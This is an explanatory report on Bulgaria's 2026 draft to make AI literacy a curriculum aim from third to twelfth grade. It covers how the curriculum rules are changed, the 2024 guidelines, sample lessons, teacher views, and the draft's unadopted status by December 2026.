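# Bulgaria's plan to bring AI into school lessons from third grade

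## What is the plan, and how does Bulgaria decide what schools teach?

In February 2026 Bulgaria's Ministry of Education and Science presented a "Vision for the use of AI in class". It would make working with artificial intelligence a stated aim of lessons from third grade, when pupils are about nine, to twelfth grade, the last year of school. The ministry changed hands that same month. Krasimir Valchev was still in office on 6 February, according to *Outgoing Education Minister Valchev* (2026) by BTA, the state news agency. BTA's *Caretaker Government Sworn In, Election Set for April 19* (2026) reports that a caretaker cabinet under Andrey Gurov took its oath on 19 February. Sergey Ignatov took over the ministry, and BTA's *Caretaker Ministers Assume Posts* quotes his call for "calm and predictability". Most of the drafting presumably happened under Valchev, but the ministry was under Ignatov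 when it put draft changes to the national curriculum standard out for public comment in early March, about six weeks before the election.

The national broadcaster BNT reported in *Artificial intelligence in schools* that the changes could reach classrooms as early as the next school year, with training for teachers. How realistic this timeline is depends on how Bulgaria makes its school rules.

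### From the law to the lesson

Bulgarian children start first grade in the year they turn seven. Primary school covers grades I to IV (roughly ages seven to ten), lower secondary covers grades V to VII (eleven to thirteen), and upper secondary covers grades VIII to XII (fourteen to eighteen). Third-graders are therefore in primary school, where one class teacher usually teaches most subjects.

What that teacher has to teach comes down through several layers of rules:

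| Rule | What it settles | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool and School Education Act | The aims of schooling and the list of national standards that must exist | Parliament |
| Ordinance No. 5 (2015), the standard for general education | What pupils should know and be able to do by the end of each stage | The education minister, after public consultation |
| Ordinance No. 4 (2015), the timetable plan | Which subjects pupils take and for how many hours | The education minister, after public consultation |
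| Subject syllabus | Aims, topics and expected results for one subject in one grade | The education minister, by order |
| Textbook | The material on the page | Publishers write it, the ministry approves it |

Parliament has to vote only on the Act, and the minister can change the standard. The minister adopted the standard on 30 November 2015 because the Act required one, according to the ministry's consultation notice, *Проект на Наредба за изменение и допълнение на Наредба № 5* (2018) ("Draft ordinance amending Ordinance No. 5"). The government's consultation portal files any change to the standard as an "act of a minister". Ministers amended it in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and the ministry gave its reasons for further changes in *Мотиви към проект на Наредба за изменение и допълнение на Наредба 5* (2023).

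If the minister added an AI skill for the youngest pupils to the standard, it would be something they should be able to do by the end of fourth grade, because Ordinance No. 5 describes competences for the end of a stage. Nine-year-olds would be taught it once it was included in a third-grade syllabus, for example in mathematics or Bulgarian. Publishers could then write material to fit that syllabus. An article that the ministry added in *Наредба за изменение и допълнение на Наредба № 5 от 2015 г* (2019) lets teachers plan their own lessons, provided they pursue the syllabus's aims and reach its expected results in the hours available. A syllabus can therefore require teachers to have pupils check a chatbot's answer, while letting them decide how to teach the lesson.

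Since the 2024/25 school year, the state has supplied free textbooks for all twelve grades, according to Eurydice's *National reforms in school education* (2024), a European Commission overview of national school policy. Before that, it supplied them only up to seventh grade. If a curriculum change requires new textbooks, the state now pays for them in every grade affected.

Changing the Act is slower and seldom enough on its own. Eurydice gives an example from March 2024, when parliament amended the Act to give school-leavers another sitting of their final exams. The ministry then had to draft a change to a separate ordinance on assessment before any pupil could use the new right. An AI clause in the Act would need a similar follow-up change to an ordinance.

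The ministerial route is quicker, though next September still leaves little time. Before the 2023 amendments, the ministry spent nearly two years reviewing the existing syllabuses with teachers, psychologists and specialists in teaching methods. A general revision of the curriculum is also under way. Georgi Valchev, who was minister by June 2026, wants to finish it by the end of 2027 instead of 2029 (BTA, *Education Minister*, 2026). The AI amendments are much narrower. A minister could sign them within months, but the syllabuses and books could then take much longer.

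A minister who wants to amend an ordinance has to consult the public first. The ministry posts the draft and its reasons on the portal, and anyone may comment, typically for thirty days. In 2018 the consultation on Ordinance No. 5 ran from 15 August to 14 September, entirely within the school holidays. The consultation on the timetable plan ran from 10 February to 12 March 2026, according to the ministry's notice, *Проект на Наредба за изменение и допълнение на Наредба № 4* (2026). It opened under Krasimir Valchev and closed under Ignatov, so a change of minister need not interrupt a consultation. Afterwards officials compile a table of the comments. *Справка за отразяване на постъпилите предложенията от обществените консултации* (2023) lists who wrote, how the message arrived, what the writer proposed, whether the ministry accepted it and, if not, why. One entry is from a history and geography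 teacher at a language school in Varna, who emailed her remarks on the geography section. The ministry can reject such proposals but must give a reason.

### What "AI in class" can mean

Generative AI, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, is software that produces text, images or other content on request. It learns patterns from a very large amount of existing material and uses them to compose something new, so its answers read fluently but can be wrong. AI literacy means knowing roughly how such software works, using it for a purpose, checking what it produces and judging when not to use it.

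Pupils can learn about AI, as a subject in itself, or learn with AI, using it as a tool to study something else. At a meeting hosted by the OECD and the Slovak government, Krasimir Valchev added a third aim. According to BTA's *Minister Valchev Takes Part in Meeting on Future of AI in Education*, he said pupils should learn "about AI, with AI, and beyond AI", by which he meant that they should also be able to manage without it.

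Bulgarian schools already offer examples of both. Az-buki, the ministry's education weekly, described fifth- and sixth-graders at a Sofia school learning about AI by building chatbots and trying out machine learning (software that finds its own rules in data) for an open lesson. It also reported that sixth-graders in Burgas used AI to make quiz games on the planets and on kinds of trees. The Burgas students no doubt learned something about AI too, but they were mainly studying planets and trees.

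The other distinction is who operates the AI tool. The Burgas pupils made direct use of AI, meaning they operated the tool themselves. In teacher-led use, the teacher operates it, either in front of the class or at home the evening before. Petinka Karcheva, a primary teacher who spoke to BNT, hopes AI will give her worksheets and visual exercises at several levels of difficulty for fourth-graders who struggle with division. Her pupils might work only on paper, without using AI themselves.

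The two distinctions are independent of each other. In its guidelines for schools, the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science (2024) suggests an exercise called "The pupil or AI", in which pupils write an essay, an AI tool produces another on the same topic, and the class compares the two for perspective, depth and creativity. If the teacher runs the tool, the class learns about AI without any pupil using it. So "AI from third grade" could describe four kinds of lesson. They differ in cost and in which laws apply, and research on one is weak evidence about another.

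### What came before

The Vision had several forerunners, but only the oldest, a subject called computer modelling, placed an obligation on schools. It has been compulsory for third-graders since the 2018/19 school year, and schools must follow its syllabus as they would any other. It takes about one lesson a week, much of it spent on simple programming, in which children snap together coloured blocks of commands to move a character across the screen. The subject was introduced well before anyone proposed AI lessons for nine-year-olds, and it is an obvious place to put them. The Vision also covers ordinary subjects, whose teachers did not choose to teach computing.

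In 2020 the ministry wrote its first long paper on the topic, *Изкуствения интелект в образованието и науката* ("Artificial intelligence in education and science"), with scholars from the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences and two Sofia universities. The ministry's goal was industrial: it wanted Bulgaria to become a regional centre for AI education and research by 2025, with schools supplying the talent. It proposed a network of high-technology vocational schools with close ties to business, a method for spotting gifted pupils early, and incentives to keep them in the country. It also noted that pupils sometimes have better digital skills than their teachers, and proposed bringing in working technologists for a few hours a week.

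The paper discusses younger children mostly as future engineers. One of its goals is to build up science and computer skills "from early childhood", but in the chapter on universities the ministry wrote that the teaching of AI should begin at secondary level. AI-based teaching tools were to be piloted in some universities, then in a limited number of innovative schools, and used widely only after 2025. Six years later, the ministry proposes to bring AI into lessons for all pupils from age nine.

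Schools did not have to follow any of this. The pages are marked "draft", the ministry called the text a "living document", and one chapter still contains what looks like a reviewer's complaint about the "inexplicable" disproportion of the passage. The paper proposed a council on AI in education to work out how to update syllabuses flexibly. That focus was fair, since the slow part of the system lies between the standard and the textbook.

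Then ChatGPT arrived, and pupils had access to the technology before schools had decided how to treat it. BTA's *AI Implementation Framework for Schools to Be Developed* reports that Galin Tsokov, the minister at the time, promised a framework within weeks to set the boundaries of AI use in schools. More than 40 experts joined his working group on digital technology in education, according to the national radio, BNR. Az-buki adds that the members included teachers, principals and representatives of large technology companies. The group produced the 2024 guidelines.

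The ministry's guidelines on AI in education are better dated to February 2024 than to May 2024, the date given in *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Education System*, a page from the EU's online safety programme for children, Better Internet for Kids. The ministry's own file is marked "draft as of January 2024" and has 19 February 2024 in its name. May is too late because *Deputy Minister Miteva*, an account of a deputy minister presenting the guidelines to school principals, was on the ministry's website by April.

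The core of the guidelines is a list of seven principles. Some are too general to settle anything (AI should help all pupils reach their educational goals), but others would change what happens in a classroom:

- Teachers and pupils should keep personal information out of AI tools unless the tool gives clear guarantees of protection.
- Pupils should learn to cite their use of AI openly, and answer for it if they don't.
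- AI may recommend a mark, but the teacher decides it and remains responsible for it.

The ministry also suggested that teachers assess new things, such as how critically a pupil treats AI output, which comes close to making AI literacy part of a grade. The examples in the main text mostly suit older pupils, and include a ninth-grade biology lesson on photosynthesis, anomalies in physics data and copyright cases. A third-grade teacher would find less to use, though nine-year-olds could finish stories that AI begins.

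The guidelines are now outdated as an introduction to AI, and parts were doubtful from the start. The ministry assured teachers that users completely control these systems and that there is no danger of the systems acting autonomously, but AI agents can now carry out long chains of actions after one instruction. In a footnote, the ministry says the human brain has about 86 billion "parameters" and compares this with the size of language models. That figure is roughly the number of neurons, whereas a model's parameters correspond more closely to the connections between neurons, which are far more numerous. Mistakes like these matter more once teachers must teach AI literacy, because many will start from the ministry's explanations.

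Schools were free to ignore the guidelines, which the ministry's press office described as neither mandatory nor binding when it published them. Better Internet for Kids says that they "govern" the use of AI in schools, but also that they do not bind anyone. In practice much depended on the principal, and a pupil in one town could have clear rules about AI while a pupil in the next had none.

In 2025 Democratic Bulgaria, a centre-right alliance then in opposition, proposed writing AI into the Act itself. Its bill would make digital competence, "including the ability to use modern technologies and AI-based applications", a specific objective of general education and require the state to actively promote new technology in schools, according to BTA's *Democratic Bulgaria Tables Amendments to Education Act to Prioritize AI*. The broad package also included a new subject called "Virtues" and a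 ban on teachers using mobile phones in class. A bill from Elisaveta Belobradova and other MPs, probably the same one, came up for first reading alongside rival amendments from the cabinet, according to BTA's *MPs to Debate Pre-school and School Education Act Revisions on First Reading*, which also mentions a national strategy for digitisation and AI in education.

A bill places no duty on schools until parliament passes it, and even if passed, this one would have left lesson content to the minister's ordinances. But it would have made the aim harder to remove, because an aim in the Act binds every later minister until another parliamentary majority repeals it. A minister can add an aim to Ordinance No. 5 or remove it without a vote in parliament, and at least four people ran the education ministry between early 2024 and June 2026.

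## What would pupils learn about AI and do with it under the plan?

The plan consists of two documents. The Vision describes how the ministry would like lessons to use AI, but teachers do not have to follow it. The draft would bind teachers through the syllabuses.

BTA's *Ombudsman Backs Proposed Integration of AI in School Curricula* reports that the ministry's draft pairs AI with digital literacy. Pupils would learn "critical and ethically responsible interaction" with AI and use it to support their learning, while still doing the learning themselves. Their teacher would become an "intellectual mentor".

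These aims are broad, though they make it fairly clear what kind of skill the ministry wants. Neither BTA nor BNT reports what results it expects at each stage of school, such as what a fourth-grader would have to do to show that skill. They also don't report which subjects would change or whether nine-year-olds would use AI tools themselves.

### Knowing, using, checking, refusing

In March 2026, the month the draft came out, the software companies' association BASSCOM finished a study of schools' readiness for AI on behalf of the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science. Drawing on UNESCO's work, its researchers divided what pupils need into understanding AI, using it, judging its output, and knowing its ethical and social effects. The draft probably takes a similar approach, since the ombudsman found it largely in line with UNESCO's guidance.

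A third-grader can understand a large part of how AI works without any of the mathematics, and a good way to start is to contrast it with computer modelling. In that subject, the child chooses every command the on-screen character follows. If the character walks into a wall, the child can find the block of code that sent it there. A chatbot's behaviour comes mostly from patterns in its training material, so there is no such block to find when it gives a wrong answer.

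Using AI means searching, making things and solving problems with it. Older pupils can mostly do this without lessons, though they may need practice telling the tool what they already know and how they will use the answer.

Checking is harder to teach because it covers several skills. A pupil can check a fact by looking it up in another source. Disinformation is false material that someone spreads on purpose, so the pupil also has to ask who made it and why. Algorithmic bias is a consistent slant in what software produces, for example against one group of people, and it rarely shows in a single answer. A class could look for it by asking the software for twenty pictures of a doctor and counting how many show women.

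Pupils should also refuse to use AI for some things. The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science (2024) included a chapter on risks and prohibited uses in its guidelines, and pupils would have to learn some of those limits if the ministry moved them into the standard. The limits are probably the easiest part for nine-year-olds, because they can follow a rule such as "never give it a friend's name or photo" without knowing how the software works. Twelfth-graders face harder questions, such as how much of an essay AI can rewrite before the work stops being their own.

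### The same skill at four ages

The four stages in Ordinance No. 5 end with grades IV, VII, X and XII, because Bulgaria splits upper secondary school in two. An AI skill taught throughout school therefore needs four versions, each harder than the last.

The public accounts do not contain those four versions. The sequence below is only an illustration of how one skill, checking an answer, could develop:

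- **Grades III–IV.** The teacher shows the class a short AI-written text about Musala, Bulgaria's highest mountain, in which the height is wrong. Pupils find the right figure, 2,925 metres, in a book.
- **Grades V–VII.** The book no longer contains the answer. Pupils have to find two independent sources, and learn that two websites with the same copied paragraph count as one.
- **Grades VIII–X.** Pupils read an AI-written account of the Second Balkan War of 1913, which Bulgaria fought against its former allies. Every date is right, but the account leaves out one side's reasons, and pupils have to notice.
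- **Grades XI–XII.** Pupils use AI on a long piece of work, keep a record of what they asked and what they changed, and then defend the result aloud without the tool.

The demands on pupils rise most between seventh and tenth grade. Through seventh grade, a pupil can find the mistake by comparing two statements. From tenth grade, there may be no false statement, so the pupil has to know the subject well enough to see what is missing.

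If the ministry wrote only that pupils at each stage "use AI critically", it would leave all of this to the people who write the syllabuses. The history syllabus might then require far more than the biology one.

The ministry would presumably expect pupils finishing twelfth grade to have skills that build on nine earlier years of lessons. If the change starts in every grade at once, the oldest pupils will have had none of those lessons. If it starts in third grade and moves up one grade a year, it will reach twelfth grade only in its tenth year. The ministry has used gradual starts before. Az-buki reported in 2021 that it planned to bring in a new computing subject over three years, beginning with fifth grade in 2021/22. BNT reported that the AI changes could begin as early as the next school year, but that leaves open which grades would go first.

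### One subject or all of them

AI would most likely be included in existing subjects. BTA's and BNT's reports give no sign of a new subject called artificial intelligence. The teachers BNT interviewed talk about mathematics and Bulgarian, and the draft changes the standard for general education as a whole. A new subject would also need weekly lessons in Ordinance No. 4, the timetable plan. The European Commission and the OECD chose the same approach in their framework for AI literacy. According to ZUOV, Serbia's institute for improving education, the framework was published on 18 June 2026, more than three months after the Bulgarian draft went out for comment.

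Bulgaria has tried teaching computing both as a separate subject and across other subjects. In 2018, during his earlier time as minister, Krasimir Valchev announced computer modelling as a separate subject for third-graders. In the same speech he said that "digital skills will have to be integrated across all subjects", according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's *Minister Krasimir Valchev the role of education is to prepare young people*. Schools had to teach the separate subject, but the promise to integrate digital skills was much harder to check because no particular lesson had to change.

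The AI plan could run into the same difficulty, because when a skill belongs to every subject, each teacher can reasonably assume that a colleague is teaching it. This matters less in third grade, where the class teacher can introduce fact-checking in a reading lesson and return to it in mathematics the next day. From fifth grade, pupils have a different teacher for each subject, so somebody has to decide whether the Bulgarian-language teacher or the history teacher explains why a chatbot might make up a quotation.

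A compromise would be to teach how AI works in computing lessons and have pupils practise using and checking it in other lessons. Pupils already study computer modelling in third and fourth grade, and the ministry planned a subject for fifth to seventh grade that would build on it. Teachers who are used to explaining programs would then explain the basics of AI. The draft may include such a division, but BTA and BNT do not mention one.

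### What the phrases would mean in a lesson

"Interaction" is the most demanding word in the plan. Pupils can learn about AI from a talk or a poster, but interacting with it requires someone to put a question to a tool and do something with the reply. In third grade, the teacher could type in what the class suggests. By tenth grade, pupils would probably have to use AI themselves to show critical interaction.

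Pupils have to understand an AI's reply before they can judge whether it is true. Ganka Topalova, who teaches Bulgarian language and literature, told BNT that critical thinking is the biggest problem among pupils in both lower and upper secondary school. She said they increasingly struggle to extract and interpret information, and often don't know words that teachers consider basic. Topalova sees AI as a challenge that makes pupils think carefully about information. That may work for those who read well. For the others, AI lessons have to start with reading comprehension, with the teacher asking what each sentence claims before the class discusses whether it is right.

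Being "ethically responsible" means that pupils admit when they have used AI and keep personal details out of it. Teachers can observe both habits, which are much like those in the 2024 guidelines. But teachers have to make it safe for pupils to admit using AI. If a pupil who admits to using a chatbot loses marks and one who hides it does not, the class will learn to hide it.

Whether AI supports learning depends on what the lesson is for. BNT suggests that AI could help pupils visualise the works they read in literature lessons. If pupils see a generated picture of the hero before they open the book, they may not try to imagine him themselves. A teacher who shows it afterwards can ask which details are wrong and have pupils find the line that proves it, so they have to go back to the text. A simple test for any such use is whether pupils could do a similar task the next day without the tool.

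An "intellectual mentor" would spend less of the lesson explaining and more of it asking pupils how they reached an answer and why they believe it. With twenty pupils and a forty-minute lesson, a teacher who did nothing else would have two minutes for each, so mentoring would mean group work, or talking to a few pupils each lesson while the rest do other work. The ministry presents AI as a way to free up time for this. Vladimir Stanchev, who directs its project management department, said AI would assist teachers with administration and with adapting material to individual children, and would "certainly not replace" them, according to Fakti's *MES launches large-scale project for over 120 million euros for artificial intelligence* (2026). AI could plausibly save time on paperwork, but whether it does so on lesson material depends on how long the teacher needs to check what the tool has produced.

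### What teachers and pupils told BNT

The teachers BNT interviewed mostly welcomed the plan, but they looked forward to help with their own work, such as the worksheets Petinka Karcheva hopes for. Yulia Kyurkchieva, a mathematics teacher, would have AI generate problems of one type and quickly check the answers, so that she can spot gaps in pupils' knowledge early. BNT also mentions grammar exercises for Bulgarian lessons, and reports that primary teachers expect the greatest benefits for children with special educational needs and for the most advanced pupils.

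Teachers lead all of this use, and none of it requires a change to Ordinance No. 5. A teacher can already prepare worksheets with AI. No teacher in BNT's report describes a lesson in which pupils learn to work with AI.

BNT also presents AI as a quick and objective way to assess pupils. This is reasonable for sums, where answers are right or wrong. Marking essays consistently is useful too, but a tool may still mark them unfairly if its standard is poor, for instance if it rewards length.

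The two twelfth-graders in BNT's report already use AI for schoolwork. Vasil Kamburov uses it for presentations and homework, mainly to find information. When BNT asked whether he relies on it entirely or checks what it gives him, he said he uses it as a tool to improve his work, but didn't say whether he checks it. Atanas Chalakov takes the AI's information, makes a plan, writes down what he knows himself and combines the two. He can compare the AI's answer with his own knowledge on familiar topics, but on a new topic he would need another source, and he doesn't mention one.

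Two pupils in a television report can both use AI without help from school, and neither describes checking it. They are too few to represent the whole country, but they help illustrate where the lessons would start for the oldest grades.

Karcheva and Kyurkchieva also want limits. Karcheva said teachers must "clearly define the boundaries that children should not cross". Kyurkchieva does not believe that AI will replace writing, drawing or calculating. This is a substantial limit in primary school, where much of the teaching is in writing and calculating.

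### A fourth-grade lesson on division

Karcheva's division worksheets illustrate such a limit. She has to help fast, average and slow pupils at the same time. BNT does not cover an actual lesson, but one could go like this.

The class is dividing 812 by 4. Eight hundreds shared among four gives two hundreds each. The single ten cannot be shared among four, so the answer has no tens. That ten and the two ones make twelve, which gives three each, so the answer is 203. Some children forget the zero in the middle and write 23.

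The evening before, the teacher looks through the exercise books and sees who makes this mistake. She asks an AI tool for three worksheets, without giving it any names:

| Worksheet | Example | What the pupil practises |
|---|---|---|
| With drawings of hundreds, tens and ones | 408 ÷ 4 = 102 | Seeing why the middle place is empty |
| Ordinary practice | 618 ÷ 6 = 103 | Writing the zero without a drawing |
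| Word problems | 50 children, minibuses with 8 seats each | Deciding what to do with a remainder |

The tool writes the worksheets in about a minute, and the teacher checks them. Current AI models rarely get sums like these wrong, so she is more likely to find a drawing with one block too many, a remainder on a sheet that should have none, or a layout from English-language schoolbooks that her pupils have never seen. She corrects these and decides which pupil gets which sheet.

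The pupils work on paper. A pupil with the first sheet circles groups of blocks and sees that there are no tens to hand out. A pupil with the third finds that 50 divided by 8 is 6 with 2 left over, and has to realise that the school needs a seventh minibus for the last two children. Everyone can check their answer by multiplying back. A child who wrote 23 for the first problem gets 23 × 4 = 92 instead of 812.

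Kyurkchieva's idea would apply after the lesson. If the tool also marked the answers, it could show the teacher that six children still drop the zero while two have trouble with the four times table. She would then teach the two groups differently the next day.

This could be a very good lesson, but the pupils have learned nothing about AI and may not even know it was involved. For the lesson to count towards the draft's aims, the teacher would have to add something, such as showing the class an AI-written solution that ends in 23 and asking them to find the mistake. She would probably have to tell the tool to make that mistake, because current models seldom make arithmetic mistakes that nine- and ten-year-olds can catch. From a staged mistake, pupils might conclude that chatbots are bad at sums, which is no longer true, and overlook the mistakes chatbots do make.

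A better exercise might be to ask the tool about the pupils' own school or village. The children know more about these places than the tool can tell them, and any invented details would be genuine mistakes by the tool. But this exercise belongs in a lesson on local history or Bulgarian, which is a reason to set separate AI aims for each subject.

In a third version, the pupils use the tool themselves. A child stuck on 812 ÷ 4 can ask it for the answer, get 203 and move on without dividing anything. If the school has set up the tool to give only hints, the hint might be a question about what happens to the single ten, and the child still has to do the thinking. An older pupil working out the average rainfall in Plovdiv for a climate lesson can reasonably leave the division to a machine, but fourth graders are still learning to divide.

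The ministry has described something similar for pupils who fall behind. In the example Fakti reports, a child misses a week of school, and AI works out what the class covered and offers lesson units and self-tests. This could help a child who was ill when the class learned about the empty place. But the child would be working alone with the tool when the new idea is hardest, with no teacher watching for mistakes. A short conversation with the teacher afterwards would show whether the child understood the idea or just guessed correctly on the self-test.

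### The ministry's reasons

BTA's and BNT's reports on the draft do not include the ministry's reasons for it, but its ministers and officials have argued for AI in schools on other occasions. The readiness study adds another argument.

That argument is that pupils already use AI and schools have fallen behind. According to the study's introduction, generative AI is entering schools faster than the system can make rules for it, and pupils and teachers are experimenting on their own. The ministry wants to move from spontaneous to responsible use. The premise looks sound for the pupils surveyed, nearly 95% of whom use AI for learning, according to BNR's *95% of Bulgarian students use AI for learning purposes* (2026). But this is one figure for pupils of different ages, in schools that volunteered. It strongly supports lessons in the upper grades but provides little evidence about third-graders.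 It also supports teaching checking and honesty more than teaching use, since the pupils evidently started using AI without lessons.

Another reason is to prepare pupils for adult life. Krasimir Valchev made this case in 2025, judging by the title of BTA's *Schools Must Prepare Students for Age of Artificial Intelligence, Says Education Minister*, and in 2018 he made much the same case for digital skills and the labour market. But a child who entered third grade in September 2026 will leave school in 2036, and nobody knows what the tools will look like by then. Parts of the ministry's own 2024 guidelines went out of date within two years. It therefore makes little sense to train nine-year-olds to operate today's chatbots. It is better to teach them to ask how a claim could be checked, because that skill does not depend on the product.

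In BTA's *AI Should Help School Students and Support Teachers, Education Minister Says*, Krasimir Valchev argued that education should stay conservative in its core mission but innovative in its methods, and that the humanities, ethics and mathematics would matter more in the age of AI. That is a good argument for protecting the time those subjects have. It supports the draft only if AI lessons strengthen those subjects, as when pupils return to a text to correct a picture, rather than just taking time from them.

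The third argument is that AI would help in practice by adapting material to each child and doing some of teachers' work. Karcheva's worksheets show that this help is needed. That supports buying tools and training teachers, but it does not explain why lessons should aim to teach every pupil from third grade to work with AI.

Neither BTA nor BNT reports why the plan starts in third grade. The most likely explanation is convenience, since computer modelling already starts then. When Krasimir Valchev introduced that subject, its stated objective was for children to create with visual digital tools from a very early age. This shows that the ministry was willing to start young, but it isn't evidence that children gain more by starting at nine than at eleven.

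A better argument for starting in third grade is that children may come across chatbots at home before any teacher has told them that a fluent answer can be false. A teacher could explain this to a nine-year-old in a single lesson, without giving the child an account. This makes a fairly good case for teaching third graders about AI. Having them use it directly would need separate evidence about what the law permits and how such use affects learning.

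### What is still missing

The ombudsman pointed out that there is no clear way to assess the new skills. Some are easy enough to test. A teacher could hand out an AI-written text with four false statements and count how many each pupil finds. That measures fact-checking on one topic, and a pupil who already knows the topic will do better. Ethical responsibility is much harder to assess, because a pupil can describe the right behaviour in a test and do the opposite at home. Teachers could ask each pupil for a short record of how they used AI in a project, but a pupil could use AI to invent it. Asking pupils to explain their work aloud is more reliable but takes longer.

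Without an agreed way to assess these skills, some schools will probably not assess them at all, and busy teachers will then skip teaching them. Other schools will probably grade whatever is easiest to count, such as whether a pupil can define "algorithm".

The public accounts don't describe teaching methods either. This is less of a fault in the draft itself, since teachers largely choose their own methods, but they have to learn those methods somewhere. Lyuba Georgieva, a primary teacher in Sofia, told Az-buki that she had tried AI for her own purposes out of curiosity but did not know how to bring it into her lessons. She learned how on an introductory course that a foundation and an education website organised for more than a thousand primary teachers. If a teacher curious enough to experiment needed a course, her less interested colleagues will need one too.

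Limits on use are also unsettled. The ombudsman recommended that the ministry consider a list of certified and safe tools, which suggests that the draft did not include one. Teachers would also need to know which tasks are off limits, perhaps including any in which the tool does what the lesson is meant to teach. Schools would also have to decide which devices pupils use. In May 2025 the ministry proposed banning mobile phones in schools except for educational, medical or emergency purposes, BTA reported. An AI exercise would presumably count as educational, but a school that has just stopped pupils from using their phones may not want to allow them for lessons, and would then need computers or tablets.

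Lesson time may be the hardest thing to find. The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science had changes to the timetable plan open for comment that spring, but the first reason it published for them was individual timetables for pupils with special educational needs. Neither BTA nor BNT mentions extra lessons for AI. By contrast, the planned computing subject for fifth to seventh grade was to have one and a half lessons a week, half a lesson more than the subject it replaced. If AI is spread across existing subjects, it will have to share their time. Ten minutes a week over thirty weeks comes to five hours, or seven and a half forty-minute lessons. If those minutes come out of mathematics, a fourth-grade teacher has that much less time for children who are still struggling with it.

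## What has been adopted, funded and built since February 2026?

Ten months after the ministry presented the Vision, schools have a portal with ready-made AI lessons, and the ministry has a large budget for digital tools. There is still no public sign that a minister has adopted the draft. Unless one has, teachers are not required to bring AI into third-grade lessons in 2026/27. According to BNT, that is the first school year in which the changes could have reached classrooms.

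### The draft in December 2026

An amendment to Ordinance No. 5 becomes law once the minister signs it and the State Gazette, Bulgaria's official journal, publishes it. The last stages can go quickly. In 2023 the Ministry of Education and Science received the Varna teacher's remarks on 24 July and, judging by the file name, had its table of replies ready by 25 August. According to the text on the ministry's website, the Gazette published the amendment in issue 75 on 1 September, and it took effect the same day, about two weeks before lessons began.

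At that speed, the AI draft could have become law by mid-May. If the public had the usual thirty days to comment, the consultation ended in early April, leaving Ignatov about two weeks to act before the election, so the decision on the draft has probably fallen to Georgi Valchev.

No AI amendment to the ordinance has surfaced since then, nor has a table of replies or a new third-grade syllabus. An amendment could have appeared in the Gazette without press coverage, but the ministry would have had good reason to announce this one. When Georgi Valchev opened the portal in October, he described it as a basis for pilot projects, which would be an odd way to describe materials for lessons that had just become compulsory. Most likely, the draft is still waiting for a decision or the ministry has quietly dropped it.

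An adopted amendment would also have to be specific. The first paragraph of the 2023 amendment, for example, rewrites one line of a table in the annex on Bulgarian, under the lower secondary stage and the communication area of competence. The line describes what "the pupil" can do as a result of the lessons. An AI amendment in the same form would specify the subjects, stages and expected results. Readers can check for adoption by searching the Gazette for an amendment to Ordinance No. 5 dated after early April 2026, and then looking for a ministerial order changing a third-grade syllabus.

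Headlines can give the mistaken impression that the draft has become law. *Изкуственият интелект влиза в часовете от 3. до 12. клас* ("Artificial intelligence enters lessons from grades 3 to 12"; Атанасов, 2026), published in the newspaper Standart, names the same grades as the draft but reports on the opening of the portal. The portal is a free collection of lessons that requires no amendment, and teachers are not obliged to use it.

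Some third-graders will no doubt come across AI in class this year because their teacher likes the idea, but that was already possible before the Vision. The draft was supposed to bring AI into every class, including those of teachers who would rather not use it.

### Three ministers and a longer reform

The plan has been through three ministers in less than a year:

| Date in 2026 | Minister | Step |
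|---|---|---|
| February | Krasimir Valchev, then Sergey Ignatov | The ministry presents the Vision |
| Early March | Sergey Ignatov | The draft opens for public comment |
| 11 March | Sergey Ignatov | Officials present a digital project worth over €126 million |
| June | Georgi Valchev | The minister sets an earlier end date for the general syllabus reform and calls for clear rules on AI |
| 24 September | Georgi Valchev | The minister speaks about AI in the classroom |
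| 5 October | Georgi Valchev | The ministry opens a portal with lessons from Intel |

Georgi Valchev has not publicly committed to the draft, as far as his reported remarks show. His main curriculum project is the general revision of the syllabuses. According to BTA, he called the 2029 date he inherited "far too long" and linked his own target, the end of 2027, to textbooks, because the ministry wants to settle lesson content and textbooks together.

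It would make sense to put the AI aims into that revision. Otherwise publishers might have to change a third-grade book for AI and again soon afterwards for the general reform, with the state paying both times. The disadvantage is the delay, since the end of 2027 falls in the middle of a school year and the first full year under the new syllabuses would start in September 2028. A child now in third grade would be starting fifth grade by then. On the timetable that Georgi Valchev inherited, the same child would be in sixth or seventh grade when they took effect.

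The reform also differs from the draft in its stated aim, which is to reduce the burden on pupils. Georgi Valchev said that experts and teachers would look for unnecessary information to remove, while keeping "the logic of processes" and whatever helps children learn to reason. Supporters of AI lessons could argue that checking a chatbot's answer is that kind of reasoning. But advocates of every other subject will make a similar case for their own material, and AI would need new lesson time while other subjects are losing some. Valchev also said that abrupt reversals do harm in education and that ministers should build on earlier work. That makes him less likely to discard his predecessors' draft, though his remarks don't commit him to anything specific.

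He has said more about rules for using AI than about teaching AI. On 30 June, speaking for the Ministry of Education and Science, he said the education system's task was to create clear rules, and that teachers would have the leading role in bringing AI into lessons. On 24 September, Standart used the words "new rules in school" in its headline on further remarks by the head of the ministry. No ordinance or set of guidelines is known to have followed, so it is unclear whether the rules would bind schools and whether they would differ for a nine-year-old and an eighteen-year-old.

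Revising the 2024 guidelines would be the quickest way to issue rules, because it does not require amending an ordinance. Krasimir Valchev already said in June 2025 that they needed updating, according to BTA's *AI Used Ever More Actively in Education System, Says Minister Valchev* (2025). A new edition could correct the mistakes in the first and give primary teachers more guidance. But schools would be just as free to ignore it unless the minister put the important parts into an ordinance.

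### The portal

Teachers can already use sfi.mon.bg, a portal the ministry opened on 5 October 2026 at the National STEM Centre in Sofia. It offers over 100 lessons, projects and other resources from two programmes of the American chipmaker Intel, "Skills for Innovation" and "AI for Youth", according to Фокус's *AI влиза в българското училище* (2026). The materials came to Bulgaria under a memorandum of cooperation between Intel and the ministry.

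Schools pay nothing to use the portal. Georgi Valchev called it an open system that the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science would extend in the coming years. He said teachers and youth group leaders could use the pilot projects as a starting point for their own material. When the ministry presented the portal, he added that AI should stimulate pupils' development instead of giving them ready answers.

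A hundred items is a modest start. Spread evenly from third to twelfth grade, they come to about ten per grade, while a class has several hundred lessons a year. Only some of the items concern AI, because the collection covers STEM in general. The spread is probably uneven, since Intel has generally aimed AI for Youth at teenagers, so a ninth-grade computing teacher is likely to find more material than a third-grade class teacher.

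The portal is also meant to help schools use equipment they already have. The state has paid for STEM rooms and centres in many schools, and Georgi Valchev said at the opening that these now have to be filled with content, Фокус reports. This is a fairly frank admission that the rooms came before the lessons. The AI plan could face the same problem, because a ministry can equip rooms much faster than it can produce good lessons and teachers who want to give them.

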